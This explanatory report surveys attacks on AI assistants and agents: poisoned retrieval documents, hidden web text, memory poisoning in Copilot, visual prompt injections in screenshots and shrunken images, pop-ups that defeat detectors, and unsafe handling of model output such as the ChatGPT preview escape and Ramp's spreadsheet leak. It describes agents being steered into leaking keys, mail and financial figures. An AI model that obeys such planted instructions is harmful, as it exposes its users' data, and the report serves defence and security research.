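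The size of the collection had no visible effect on the attack's success, but how closely the genuine documents matched the question did. In the MS MARCO collection, the fifth-best genuine document had a similarity to the question of up to 0.82 where the attack failed, and about 0.75 on average where it succeeded. Questions that few genuine documents answer well are therefore easier to attack.

Once the item was in the context, most of the 11 open models in the test answered "Yes" on nearly all collections. In a separate test with a group of cooperating agents, the user asked for a summary of e-mails on a frequently discussed topic. One planted message caused GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024) to send out the user's SSH keys (login credentials) in over 80% of trials.

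The result is strong evidence that a determined attacker can win the ranking, but he needs to guess both the question and the embedding model. A trigger tuned on a small Qwen model reached the top five only 10% of the time when the target used OpenAI's embeddings. (Triggers tuned on OpenAI's did better elsewhere, averaging 74%.)

Other parts of a real system also hinder these attacks. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) finds that earlier poisoning attacks become much weaker once a system splits documents and reranks the passages, though an attack designed for both steps does much better. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, ran seven attacks against a simulated shopping assistant. Each attack altered the description of a product originally ranked tenth to try to get it into the assistant's three recommendations. They compared giving the altered description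 straight to the model with passing it through retrieval and reranking first.

About a fifth of the altered descriptions were not retrieved. A blunt command to ignore the task succeeded 43.5% of the time when given directly to the model, but only about 14.7% of the time in the full system, because the added text made the description less relevant to the shopper's query. Three attacks that used strings of optimised tokens succeeded less than 2% of the time in the full system and did little better when given directly to the model. Persuasive descriptions written and refined by another language model succeeded in 40% to 54% of cases. One of these did better in the full system than without it, because it repeated the shopper's query and so ranked higher in retrieval. Yin and colleagues used one fairly small model and only product data, so the exact rates may not apply to a company archive. Still,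 their results fit those of Chang and colleagues, in that retrieval filters out many attacks written without regard to it but helps some that were designed for it.

A planted passage can also do harm without containing any instructions. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) gives the example of a page that repeats the terms of a scientific question and adds misleading text. If the page takes one of the five places in the retrieval results, it displaces a genuine source, which the model then never sees.

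### Text that only the model can read

A web page or formatted e-mail contains words and rules for how to display them. A browser applies these rules, so a reader can't see white letters on a white background or letters one pixel high. The software that prepares the text for a model often discards the formatting and passes on only the words, so a white sentence produces the same tokens as a black one.

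Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) lists other places to hide text in a web page, including comments in its code, metadata fields and paragraphs that the page's style rules keep from displaying. Microsoft's Copilot processed text from all of them. A user who checked the page in a browser would have seen an ordinary article about cloud security.

The software can remove much of this before the model sees it by deleting hidden elements from the page and normalising Unicode, which means converting unusual characters to standard forms. Guo and Wei include both measures in their benchmark. Neither helps against a visible lie, like the e-mail that claimed the user's assistant was authorised to submit an employee's address. Deleting all hidden text would also remove useful content, such as the labels that screen readers read aloud to blind users. An assistant that works from screenshots receives only what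 the page displays, but an attacker can hide instructions in the pixels too.

A tool's output can also make a developer see something different from what the assistant receives. Island, a company that sells a browser for businesses, found that 0.8% of the MCP servers it examined returned deceptive control codes for the terminal, the text window in which many developers work. These codes can hide text, clear the screen or rewrite a link.

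### From one reading to later sessions

Many assistants save a user's preferences and facts about them in a memory, which the software supplies in later conversations. If an outsider can get a sentence into the memory, for example through a web page, the assistant may act on it weeks later, when the user has forgotten the page. Security researchers call this memory poisoning.

The sentence also has more authority in memory than it had on the web page, because the assistant treats a planted entry as one of the user's own preferences (Microsoft, 2026).

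CoSnitch, which Varonis made public in August 2026, included an attack of this kind on the personal version of Copilot. The researchers published a web page with hidden instructions and, playing the victim, asked Copilot to summarise it. Copilot fetched the page, saved the attacker's text to its memory of the user, and returned a normal-looking summary. In one demonstration, the researchers planted the claim that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. The entry survived password changes and logging out. The user could delete it in the settings if they knew to look, though Varonis calls it permanent.

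CoSnitch consisted of two other flaws. One let a link run a prompt as soon as the page loaded, much as Reprompt had, and the other let that prompt send data from connected mail and file accounts to an outside server. The researchers found the first by repeatedly asking Copilot why such a link could not work, until its explanations revealed an undocumented setting that made it work. Varonis told Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft patched the flaws on 18 August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* gives the severity as 8.8 out of 10. Varonis, which sells data-security products, has seen no sign that anyone used the attack. Copilot's version for companies had a memory problem too. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a researcher showed how he combined control of its long-term memory with data theft to build a lasting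 backdoor.

Businesses have tried a milder version on the public. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. In the cases Microsoft found, the prompt combined a request for a summary with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also included whole passages of advertising copy. Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in e-mail traffic over 60 days and identified 50 such prompts from 31 real companies, including health and finance businesses and one security vendor. Free tools exist for making the buttons.

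These are direct injections, like the first stage of Reprompt. The visitor asked for a summary and probably didn't know he was also endorsing the company. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked or how many memories changed, and says the effect varied between assistants and over time. It also warns that an assistant that has learned to trust a site might extend that trust to comments strangers post there.

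In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that the people demonstrating the technique are still mainly researchers. That seems right for theft and sabotage, but the buttons show that marketers already use it. Kasabji recommends recording where each memory came from and when. The software could then at least distinguish a preference the user stated from a sentence it picked up on a web page.

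### Attacks outside the laboratory

In April 2026, Google published a study of how often prompt injections occur on public web pages. Its researchers used Common Crawl, an archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion pages. They first searched for well-known injection phrases, then had Google's Gemini model judge the intent of each passage and whether it looked out of place, and finally checked the results by hand. The phrase search alone mostly found research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection, so any count based only on that search will include many pages that merely explain the subject.

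What remained differed greatly in purpose:

- **Pranks** asked assistants to change their tone, for example.
- **Guidance** asked for extra context in summaries, which Google considers benign.
- **Search manipulation** promoted one business over others, sometimes with text that an automated marketing tool seemed to have written.
- **Deterrence** told AI agents to stay away. One site tried to lure them to a page that never finished loading.
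- **Attempted theft** was rare and crude, and Google's published example was a site owner's experiment.
- **Attempted destruction** appeared on a number of sites, with commands to delete the files on the user's machine. Google thought its example unlikely to succeed.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no counts, so the rise could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The archive leaves out most social media, and the search would miss unusual wording and anything in private mail. Google makes an assistant and sells security services, so it has reasons both to stress the threat and to reassure customers. Its low opinion of the attackers' skill does not obviously serve either purpose, which makes that opinion somewhat more believable.

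Surveys of tools and skills report much higher percentages, partly because they use a different denominator. Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026, drawn from two large code libraries, MCP servers and skills. According to Infosecurity Magazine, prompt injection and tool poisoning appeared in 22% of flagged MCP servers and 26% of flagged skills. These are shares of the components that Ox had already found suspicious, not of all servers and skills, and the magazine doesn't say how many were flagged. Code that ran when a user installed or loaded the component appeared in 16% of the flagged servers and none of the flagged skills, so a scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss many attacks. Ox also reports that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed, so components that become malicious in a later version, as postmark-mcp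 did, may be less common.

Island found signs of embedded instructions or manipulated output in about 3.3% of MCP server builds. Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub, a public catalogue, and had people check its findings. The antivirus company ESET scanned far more skills, according to the blog Live in the Future. All three companies sell protection against the threats they counted.

| Source | What it examined | What it found |
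|---|---|---|
| Google | Archived public web pages, two to three billion per snapshot | A 32% rise in the malicious category over three months, without counts |
| Microsoft | Links to AI assistants in 60 days of e-mail traffic, total not stated | 50 promotional prompts from 31 companies |
| Ox, in Infosecurity Magazine | Flagged MCP servers and flagged skills, numbers not stated | Prompt injection and tool poisoning in 22% and 26% |
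| Island | Builds of MCP servers | Embedded instructions or manipulated output in about 3.3% |
| Snyk | 3,984 skills | 534 with critical security issues, 76 of the skills confirmed malicious |
| ESET, in Live in the Future | Nearly 900,000 skills | About 25,000 suspicious, over 3,000 blocked as malicious |

None of the findings in the table shows how often an assistant followed malicious instructions. Even for the same kind of component, the rates depend heavily on what is counted. Snyk found critical issues in 13% of the skills it scanned, but these include security weaknesses as well as attacks, and its reviewers confirmed 1.9% of the skills as malicious. ESET blocked about 0.3% of a much larger collection. The difference between 1.9% and 0.3% could be due to the catalogue, the date or the strictness of the test. A company deciding whether to allow skills would do better to start from these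 figures than from Ox's 26%, and even a rate of one in 300 matters to someone who installs dozens of skills.

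## Instructions hidden in screenshots and images

Some assistants operate a computer using screenshots. The software captures the screen, the model decides where to click or what to type, and the software carries out the action. Everything in the screenshot reaches the model, including advertisements and photos from outsiders. Researchers call an attack that puts instructions in this content visual prompt injection.

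### From pixels to a click

Before a model can use a screenshot, software typically resizes the image and cuts it into small patches, which an encoder turns into vectors. These vectors join those for the user's words in the context, so an advertisement in the corner of the page reaches the model along with the user's request.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, describe the work of a web agent (an assistant that operates websites) as a loop:

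1. **Observation.** The software captures the screen. Many agents also receive a list of the page's buttons, links and fields, each with a label.
2. **Proposal.** The model writes a response that recommends an action, often with an explanation.
3. **Extraction.** The software picks the command out of the response and discards the rest.
4. **Execution.** The software matches the command to a place on the page and performs the click or typing. The page changes, and the loop starts again.

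Agents differ in how they find where to act. A computer-use agent receives only the screenshot and gives screen coordinates. A browser-use agent also receives a list of elements and chooses one by its number. *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) targets SeeAct, an agent that works in two stages. SeeAct first decides on an action from the screenshot, then uses the page's code to locate the right element. An attack on the first stage changes the decision before the agent reads the code.

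### Readable text, faint text and no text

The attacker doesn't need to control the website. Dai and colleagues assume a legitimate site where a merchant or advertiser supplies the content of one region, such as an ad slot or a product photo, but cannot alter the page's code.

The simplest attack puts readable text in that region, perhaps as a notice with a button. A person could read it too, but often nobody is watching the agent work. An attacker can also make the text too faint for a person to notice, such as pale blue letters on a yellow background. The pixel values of the letters still differ from those of the background, so the model or a text-recognition program can make out the letters.

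Other prompt injections contain no words. Han and colleagues made small changes to the pixels of one picture on a page, such as a product photo, to make the agent choose that item over others that suited the user better. Averaged over four agent set-ups, the browser clicked the attacker's item in 91.9% of cases. The researchers also ran tasks to the end with SeeAct, and the agent completed the wrong purchase, booking or choice of provider in 86.9% of cases.

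These rates are for an attacker with full access to the agent's code and model, and the models were fairly old open ones. The same pictures worked 81% to 94% of the time on models closely related to the one they were made for, but only 4.5% to 23.8% on models from other families. An attacker who doesn't know which model an assistant uses would probably succeed much less often than 91.9% of the time.

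A filter that scans page text can miss all of these attacks. If the words are part of a picture, the page's code contains only the picture's address, and a wordless attack contains no text to scan. The filter does scan a pop-up built from ordinary page text, but the wording may look harmless, such as a request to sign in again. When Han and colleagues tested a detector that looks for injections in page text, their attack still succeeded 86.5% of the time.

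Extracting the text from a screenshot and running it through a text detector doesn't reliably catch prompt injection either. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested five existing detectors this way in *SnapGuard*. Averaged over eight kinds of attack, the best caught 29% and the worst caught none. Du and colleagues attribute the low detection rates to attacks that steer the agent without an explicit written instruction.

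### Instructions that appear when an image shrinks

The model may receive a different picture from the one the user sees, because many systems first shrink large images, calculating each new pixel from several old ones. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (Trail of Bits, August 2025) demonstrates pictures that look harmless at full size but display instructions once shrunk.

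In the main demonstration, a user uploaded such a picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The assistant was connected to Zapier, a service that links applications, and it e-mailed data from the user's calendar to the attacker. It did not ask for confirmation because the default configuration for the Zapier connection approved every tool call automatically.

The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, the assistant Genspark and several other systems. Google's Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture instead of the shrunken one the model received, so even a careful user would have missed the hidden instructions. The attacker has to work out how each product shrinks images, because a picture made for one shrinking method may not work with another. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), a Black Hat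 Europe talk on the same research, extends the idea to audio and other material that software transforms before the model receives it.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking them, though this would presumably reject many ordinary photos. Where shrinking is unavoidable, it recommends showing the user a preview of exactly what the model receives, which only helps if the user looks at it. It considers system design the strongest defence, including a rule that text in an image cannot start a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation. Such a rule would work however the text got into the image.

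### Brave's findings on Comet and Fellou

On 21 October 2025, the browser company Brave published *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, a post by Chaikin and Sahib that describes two attacks on competitors' AI browsers. Brave had a commercial interest in the subject because it was planning its own AI browser, but the post explains each attack step by step.

Perplexity's browser Comet lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask about it. Chaikin and Sahib hid instructions in faint blue text on the yellow background of an image. When the user took a screenshot and asked a question, the hidden text reached the model with nothing to distinguish it from the user's own words. Comet then looked up the user's e-mail address on their Perplexity account page and opened an outside URL containing that e-mail address. Chaikin and Sahib suspect that a text-recognition step extracted the hidden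 words, but they couldn't confirm this because Comet's code is not public.

The attack on the Fellou browser used visible text, not an image. Fellou resisted hidden instructions to some degree, but it sent a page's visible content to its model as soon as the user asked it to open the page. Asking Fellou to visit the attacker's page was therefore enough to trigger the attack. The browser then opened the user's Gmail, read the title of the latest message and sent it to the attacker's site in a web address.

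Brave reported the Fellou flaw on 20 August and the Comet flaw on 1 October. Its post does not mention a fix for either. In his comment on the post, also titled *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Willison noted that it was unclear whether either company had fixed its browser.

### A benchmark with ordinary-looking pop-ups

VPI-Bench, an earlier benchmark for visual prompt injection, uses pop-ups that state the malicious task openly, which a real attacker would have little reason to do. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) presents pages whose pop-ups look like the ones people close every day.

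Each page shows a screenshot of one of ten real websites, including Amazon, Booking and the BBC, with a pop-up on top. The user has asked for something ordinary, such as the cheapest 55-inch television at Walmart. Two of the six pop-ups are checks that the visitor is human, two are sign-in prompts, and two are requests for permission to send notifications or add a browser extension. The payload behind the button is a file download, a fake sign-in form or a page that requests permission. The button's destination is in the page's code but not in the screenshot.

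Ten sites, six pop-ups and three payloads make 180 pages for each kind of agent, or 360 in all. Zhang and colleagues ran each page three times per defence. Both the computer-use agent and the browser-use agent ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. The benchmark has three measures:

- **Diversion** means that the agent reaches the attacker's page.
- **Engagement** means that the agent clicks, types or otherwise interacts there before a defence steps in.
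- **Compromise** means that the agent requests the file, types something into the sign-in form or grants the permission before a defence steps in.

Downloads don't require an attacker's page, so they count only towards compromise. The researchers calculated all three measures from page addresses, recorded actions and server logs, without using another model as a judge.

They tested ten defences on the computer-use agent and eleven on the browser-use agent. WARD (in two sizes), SnapGuard and two simpler detectors examine the screenshot, and WARD can also read the page's code. The eleventh defence, tested only on the browser-use agent, reads only page text. DeAction checks whether a proposed action fits the user's task. The other four change the agent's own prompt, three by adding warnings and one by adding worked examples of refusing an attack.

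The table gives results for the computer-use agent. Zhang and colleagues also adapted each new page to each defence, with up to ten attempts, and the last column gives the results for those adapted pages.

| Defence | VPI-Bench pop-ups: first click | VPI-Bench download pages: compromise | New pages, fixed: compromise | New pages, adapted: compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 82.7% | 92.0% | not given |
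| WARD, smaller | 0.9% | 0.0% | 92.0% | 96.3% |
| WARD, larger | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 5.1% | 17.3% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 7.3% | 32.7% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Worked examples | 53.4% | 0.0% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| Three warning prompts | 62.4–75.6% | 67.3–69.2% | 96.5–98.7% | 98.7–99.3% |
| Two simpler detectors | 71.8% | 82.7% | 92.0% | 95.9–96.9% |

Four defences cut first clicks on VPI-Bench's pop-ups from 71.8% to between 0% and 7.3%. On the new pages, both versions of WARD left the agent about as exposed as no defence, with compromise rates of about 92%. The other two defences, SnapGuard and DeAction, prevented many of the fixed attacks. First clicks and compromises are different measures, so the fairest comparison uses VPI-Bench's 52 download pages, where a single click completes the attack. WARD cut compromise on those pages from 82.7% to zero, so the change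 in measure does not fully explain its failure on the new pages.

SnapGuard did well on the fixed pages largely because they looked sparse. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on the screenshot's visual complexity, which the attacker's sign-in and permission pages failed. The adapted pages could place a busy website screenshot behind the form, which is probably one reason the compromise rate then rose to 78.3%. Across all defences, adapted pages compromised the computer-use agent in 91.87% of runs and the browser-use agent in 91.99%. Pages that had succeeded against Qwen also compromised agents built on two other models, Gemma and Muse Glimmer, in 84% to 95% of runs on average, without further changes.

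Stronger protection led to more false alarms. DeAction raised an alarm in 43 of 60 harmless runs with the browser-use agent, but only 5 of 60 with the computer-use agent. Zhang and colleagues also trained the larger WARD on their own attack pages, which cut compromise to zero for both agents. But WARD then flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the computer-use agent and 76.7% for the browser-use agent, up from 1.1%. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general.

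The largest model in these tests had 30 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to the leading commercial assistants. Compromise is also a loose measure of damage, since typing any text into the fake form counts, even if it isn't a real password. The comparison between the two sets of pop-ups should still carry over, because both were tested on the same model with the same defences.

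### How far an attack gets

An attack can succeed at one stage and fail at the next. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, put a wordless image on web pages to make agents open a terminal and run a harmful command, such as copying the user's private login key. They describe one step of an agent with three equations, simplified here:

- y = M(I, b, h). The model M receives the screenshot I, the user's task b and the history h, and writes the output y.
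- a = P(y). The parser P turns this output into an action a.
- E′ = T(E, a). The action changes the computer's state from E to E′.

Each equation has its own measure of success. In 600 cases with five models, the model produced the target text in 84.5%, the parser accepted the output as the intended action in 47.0%, and the command had its intended effect in 20.3%. The test conditions may explain part of the drop from 84.5% to 47.0%. Liu and colleagues describe the first measure as offline and the other two as online, where the browser's display of the page can alter the image.

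The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of models. UI-TARS-1.5-7B produced the target text in every case, which makes it look like the most vulnerable of the five, but the command never took effect. Qwen3.5-4B produced the text in 89.2% of cases, and the attack took effect in 55.8%. UI-TARS tended to click in the wrong place or repeat itself, while another model, EvoCUA, often kept inspecting the page instead of acting.

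These failures occur because the agent lacks the skill to complete the attacks, not because it resists them. VPI-Bench's results for the browser-use agent show the same pattern. Without a defence, the agent tried to follow the injected instruction in 98.8% of runs but completed the attack in only 35.1%. It completed 59 of 63 attacks that required only a file upload, but only one of 108 that also required it to delete or edit a file. A more capable agent might complete far more of these attacks.

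An attack can also succeed without stopping the agent from doing the user's task. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs, the agent copied the target file for the attacker and then went back to installing the program the user had asked for. A test that checked only whether the agent finished the user's task would have counted this run as a success.

### The cost of catching it

SnapGuard looks for signs of an attack without using a large model. Its visual check measures how sharply brightness changes at each pixel (g) and calculates the variance across the screenshot, φ = E[g²] − (E[g])², where E is the average over all pixels. Ordinary web pages mix detailed and plain areas, which makes φ high, while many attack screenshots in the test data were unusually smooth. SnapGuard raises an alarm when φ falls below 4,450. It also runs text recognition twice, the second time with near-white areas inverted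 so that faint letters stand out, and searches the text for signs such as requests for passwords or invitations to click.

In Du and colleagues' tests, SnapGuard caught an average of 66% of attacks and raised false alarms on 9% of harmless images. It took 1.81 seconds per image on an ordinary processor. Asking GPT-4o to inspect the image took 14.5 seconds and caught 55%, with no false alarms. SnapGuard's detection rate varied widely, from 82% on one set of VPI-Bench attacks to 13% on a set of altered screenshots.

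The false-alarm rate on harmless screenshots alone was 14%. An agent takes a new screenshot at every step, so if each had an independent 14% chance of a false alarm, a ten-step task would have a 78% chance of at least one. Screenshots within a task resemble one another, so the true figure is probably lower. SnapGuard raised no false alarms in Zhang and colleagues' 60 harmless runs per agent, so the rate evidently depends on the websites.

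Altering every image before the model receives it can disrupt wordless attacks, but it also makes genuine content harder to recognise. Han and colleagues measured both effects on tasks that the agents had completed correctly without an attack:

| Treatment of images | Attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks still correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 100% |
| Slight blur | 82.5% | 100% |
| JPEG compression | 75.2% | 89.3% |
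| Moderate random noise | 81.4% | 90.2% |
| Strong random noise | 45.7% | 58.5% |

Cropping the screenshot to the part that the task needs could remove an advertisement. It would also shift whatever remained, which could disrupt some attacks. Liu and colleagues' image worked in 11 of 12 tests at the position they had prepared it for and in none of 96 at nearby positions. However, Han and colleagues prepared their pictures for several positions, and success fell only from 96.8% to 85.6% when the pictures moved. Cropping would therefore stop some attacks prepared for a single position, but not necessarily those prepared for several. The software would also have to identify the relevant part of the page before the model has processed it, and a pop-up often covers exactly that part.

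These attacks still worked when the agent received the page's structure as well as the screenshot. Han and colleagues' pictures succeeded 96.2% of the time against an agent that also read the accessibility tree, the description of a page that screen readers use. Such an agent still has to look at the picture to tell similar items apart. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the list given to the browser-use agent included each button's label but not its destination. Ordinary code could look up and check the destination before the click, though a strict check would also block legitimate sign-in and payment pages on other sites. If the model reads the page's code itself, hidden text can reach it too.

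## Generated output that other programs run or display

An assistant's answer often passes through another program before anyone reads it. OWASP defines unsafe output handling as doing too little to validate and sanitise the output before passing it on. Anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output, so OWASP compares this to giving users indirect access to extra functions. In one of its scenarios, a chatbot passes its reply straight to an extension that also has administrative functions, and the extension shuts down for maintenance.

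Unsafe output handling and prompt injection can each occur without the other. Faulty code that a developer asked for is also a different problem. If a developer asks for a login page and gets one with a security hole, the hole is a defect in the developer's product, and code review should find it. The same code becomes a case of unsafe output handling if an application runs it as soon as the model writes it. OWASP makes this distinction less sharply and includes insecure generated code among its scenarios. It also includes software packages invented by the model, which can lead developers to download malware if an attacker publishes something under the invented name.

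A false statement does harm when a reader believes it. A perfectly accurate summary can still break the page that displays it.

This can happen without an attacker. Suppose a colleague writes `costs<budget` and the summary repeats it. A browser treats a less-than sign followed by a letter as the start of a tag, so it hides the text from there to the next greater-than sign. If the assistant looks up a customer called O'Brien by pasting the name into a query, the apostrophe ends the name early and the database reports an error. The file name R&D.pdf, pasted into a command on a Linux machine, splits the command in two at the ampersand. An attacker exploits the same misreadings by choosing the text that follows the special character.

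### Web pages and scripts

Scripts are the most dangerous thing a page can contain because they run with the identity of the site that served the page. On a chat site, a script can read and do whatever the logged-in user can. Cross-site scripting (XSS) is the insertion of a hostile script into a page, and Auth0's *Trusting AI Output?* describes improper output handling as the new XSS.

The basic fix is to encode the output by replacing each special character with a code that the browser displays as that character. The set of special characters depends on where the text goes, so OWASP recommends encoding that fits the context.

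| Where the text goes | What the browser could misread | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Between tags | `<` and `&` | Write `&lt;` and `&amp;` |
| Inside a quoted attribute, such as a picture's description | The quotation mark, which ends the attribute | Write `&quot;` as well |
| Inside a string in a script | Quotation marks, backslashes, line breaks and the tag that closes the script | Use the script language's own codes |
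| Inside one field of a web address | `&`, `#` and spaces | Use percent codes, such as `%26` for `&` |
| As the whole address of a link | An address that starts with `javascript:` | Accept only approved types, such as `https:` |

Developers can easily fix unsafe output handling in one context and miss it in another. Models usually write mathematics in LaTeX, which the software library MathLive converts into HTML to display formulas in web pages. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54705* (2026), an earlier patch had made MathLive encode the commands that set links and attributes, but the commands for ordinary words inside a formula still copied their text into the page unencoded. A formula could therefore insert an image tag with a script attached. Aikido, a security company, lists every version up to 0.109.2 as affected. Version 0.110.0 encodes angle brackets and ampersands in that text too.

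Encoding displays all markup as plain characters, so it doesn't suit answers that should have headings and links. For those answers, the software can convert the Markdown to HTML and then run a sanitiser, which keeps only the tags and attributes on an approved list. The sanitiser has to run after the conversion because the conversion can create new tags.

Some answers, such as interactive charts, need working scripts. A page can show these in a sandboxed frame, an embedded page whose abilities the browser restricts. The restrictions give little protection if the frame keeps the identity of the surrounding site. Corgea, a security company, lists a flaw in a chat interface that displayed generated HTML in a sandboxed frame but let the frame both run scripts and share the chat site's identity. A script in the frame could read the user's login token and send it to another server. Users would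 have had to enter the malicious request themselves, which limits the danger, though an injected instruction could presumably get the model to write the same page.

An application that checks what users type still needs to check its output. Security.NL's *Kwetsbaarheden in AI-chatbot maakten omzeilen van guardrails mogelijk* reports that the security-testing company Pen Test Partners found flaws in the rail company Eurostar's chatbot, including cross-site scripting (XSS). The chatbot's safety check covered only the newest message, so the testers could send a harmless message and alter it later without it being checked again. Encoding the output when it was displayed would have applied even to content that got past earlier checks.

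### How a ChatGPT preview got out of its frame

ChatGPT can turn HTML that the model has written into a small working web page, called a preview. OpenAI ran previews in a restricted frame on a separate web address, and code inside could not read the ChatGPT page around it. Goyal (2026), in *Do the Math*, explains how researchers at the company Parameter nevertheless got out of the frame in October 2026. The attack worked as follows:

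1. The attacker created a conversation containing a preview and an ordinary interactive graph, then shared it through ChatGPT's public link feature.
2. When the victim opened the link, the graph loaded MathLive into the main ChatGPT page. MathLive has an on-screen keyboard that accepts messages from other windows, and it did not check who had sent them.
3. The preview sent two messages, as KIberblick's *ChatGPT* (2026) reports. One supplied HTML as the keyboard's layout, and the other made the keyboard appear. HTML from the isolated frame was now part of the main page.
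4. Browsers don't run script tags inserted in this way. The inserted HTML therefore contained a new frame without a sandbox, which inherited the identity of chatgpt.com.
5. OpenAI's content security policy, the rule that tells the browser where it may load resources from, blocked scripts written directly in the page. It allowed scripts from a handful of sites, including YouTube. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, notes that a YouTube service could be made to send the attacker's own JavaScript back, and the browser ran it.
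6. The script read the victim's session token, listed recent chats, opened a private one and sent an extract to an outside server.

The script could also take actions in the victim's account. Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026) reports that the victim at first had to press the preview button, but the researchers later made the preview open by itself. They tested only accounts they controlled and found no evidence of attacks on real users. OpenAI received the report on 18 October, fixed the flaw on 26 October and paid the researchers $5,000. Willison thought the payment was a bit low for such a serious flaw.

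The attacker was an ordinary user who had the model write what he wanted in his own conversation, so he didn't need to inject a prompt into the victim's assistant. The harm came from the way the software displayed that output in someone else's browser.

MathLive's missing check was partly due to its default settings. A changelog on Socket, a service that monitors software packages, records that MathLive had at some point stopped checking senders unless the developer turned the check on, and describes the previous setting as more secure. Infobae reports that since version 0.111.2, published on 31 October 2026, the keyboard has again accepted messages only from its own site unless a developer approves others.

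### Databases, commands and generated code

A parameterised query, which sends the name separately as a value, fixes the O'Brien look-up. OWASP recommends parameterised queries for every database operation that involves model output, but they work fully only when a developer writes the query and the model supplies a value. *Understanding and Protecting Against LLM05* (Tanner, 2025) describes a business tool that turns an analyst's question into a complete query and runs it automatically. Parameters offer little protection there because the model writes the query.

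The database account's permissions then have to set the limits. An account that can only read data cannot delete tables, whatever query the model writes. It could still read everyone's salary, so it should have access only to the data that the person asking may see. In a stricter design, developers write the queries in advance, and the model chooses one and fills in the values. Users then can't ask questions that the developers didn't foresee.

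A shell, the program that runs typed commands, gives special meaning to spaces, semicolons, ampersands and several other characters. An application that needs only one known program can start it directly and pass a file name as a separate argument, so that no shell interprets the name. This doesn't help when the model writes the whole command, as it routinely does in coding agents.

In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used coding agents. In five agents, they could run commands of their choice on the user's machine under the default settings, and in four they could also extract data from anywhere on it. None of these attacks required the user to approve anything, even though coding agents often ask before running a dangerous command. Lee and colleagues attribute the flaws mainly to inadequate policies, such as allowing file operations outside the project folder,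 and to programming mistakes. The paper does not name the agents because disclosure to the vendors was still under way.

Dangerous output may look harmless. In SymJack, an attack that Adversa AI documented and The Hacker News reported, a malicious code repository gets the agent to copy a harmless-looking file. The destination is a symbolic link, a name that leads to a different file, so the copy overwrites the agent's own configuration. When the agent next restarts, it launches the attacker's program. To prevent this, the software can check where the link leads before writing and refuse to write outside the project.

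Generated code should run in isolation, in an environment that holds only the files it needs, with no passwords and no network access. Encoding can't make it safe, because all of it consists of commands. The program that draws the briefing's chart, for example, needs the sales figures and somewhere to save a picture. Blocking the network also keeps the code from downloading a package whose name the model made up. The block has to cover domain name look-ups, which Check Point Research used to get data out of ChatGPT's code environment. TechRadar's *OpenAI patches flaw allowing silent data leakage from ChatGPT conversations* reports that OpenAI fixed a command-injection flaw in Codex, its coding assistant, the same week it patched that leak. The Hacker News lists flaws in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, that could let a prompt injection run code on the host machine,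 which isolation should prevent.

### One name, two repairs

Suppose the mail-briefing assistant lists the day's senders in an HTML report and a spreadsheet. The outsider has set his display name to `=A1<B2`. The assistant summarises the mail correctly, and the software copies the name unchanged into both files.

| | HTML report | Spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| What the program reads as a command | `<B2`, as the start of a tag | `=`, as the start of a formula |
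| What the user sees | `=A1`, and perhaps a damaged table | TRUE or FALSE, depending on two other cells |
| Repair | Encode the less-than sign | Store the cell as text |
| What the file contains afterwards | `=A1&lt;B2` | `=A1<B2`, marked as text |

HTML encoding would not protect the spreadsheet, because the name would still begin with an equals sign. The cell would also display `&lt;` instead of a less-than sign. Marking the cell as text has no effect on the web page. The software should therefore store the name unchanged and make each copy safe for its destination when writing it. If the software encoded the name on arrival, the part that writes the HTML might encode it again, and the reader of the web page would see `&lt;` instead of a less-than sign.

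CSV files, plain-text tables that spreadsheet programs can open, have no way to mark a cell as text. Developers often put an apostrophe in front of an entry that might run as a formula, which prevents the calculation but changes the data for any other program that reads the file. Excel can also treat entries that begin with a plus sign, a minus sign or @ as formulas. Putting an apostrophe before all of these would alter negative numbers and phone numbers that start with +44, so the rule has to take into account what each column should contain.

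### Spreadsheet assistants that write formulas

Storing cells as text doesn't work for an assistant that has to write formulas. Most formulas only calculate, but some contact other computers. For example, Excel's IMAGE function loads a picture from a web address, which can contain private data.

PromptArmor's *Ramp’s Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* describes an attack on the spreadsheet assistant of Ramp, a financial software company. The user had a confidential financial model in one tab and imported industry growth statistics from an outside source into another. The imported sheet contained instructions in white text on a white background. When the user asked for a comparison, the assistant collected figures from the confidential tab and, without asking, inserted an IMAGE formula with those figures in the attacker's web address. The spreadsheet then requested the image, and the figures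 appeared in the attacker's server log. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI products, reported the flaw on 19 February 2026, and Ramp said it had resolved it on 16 March. PromptArmor does not describe the fix.

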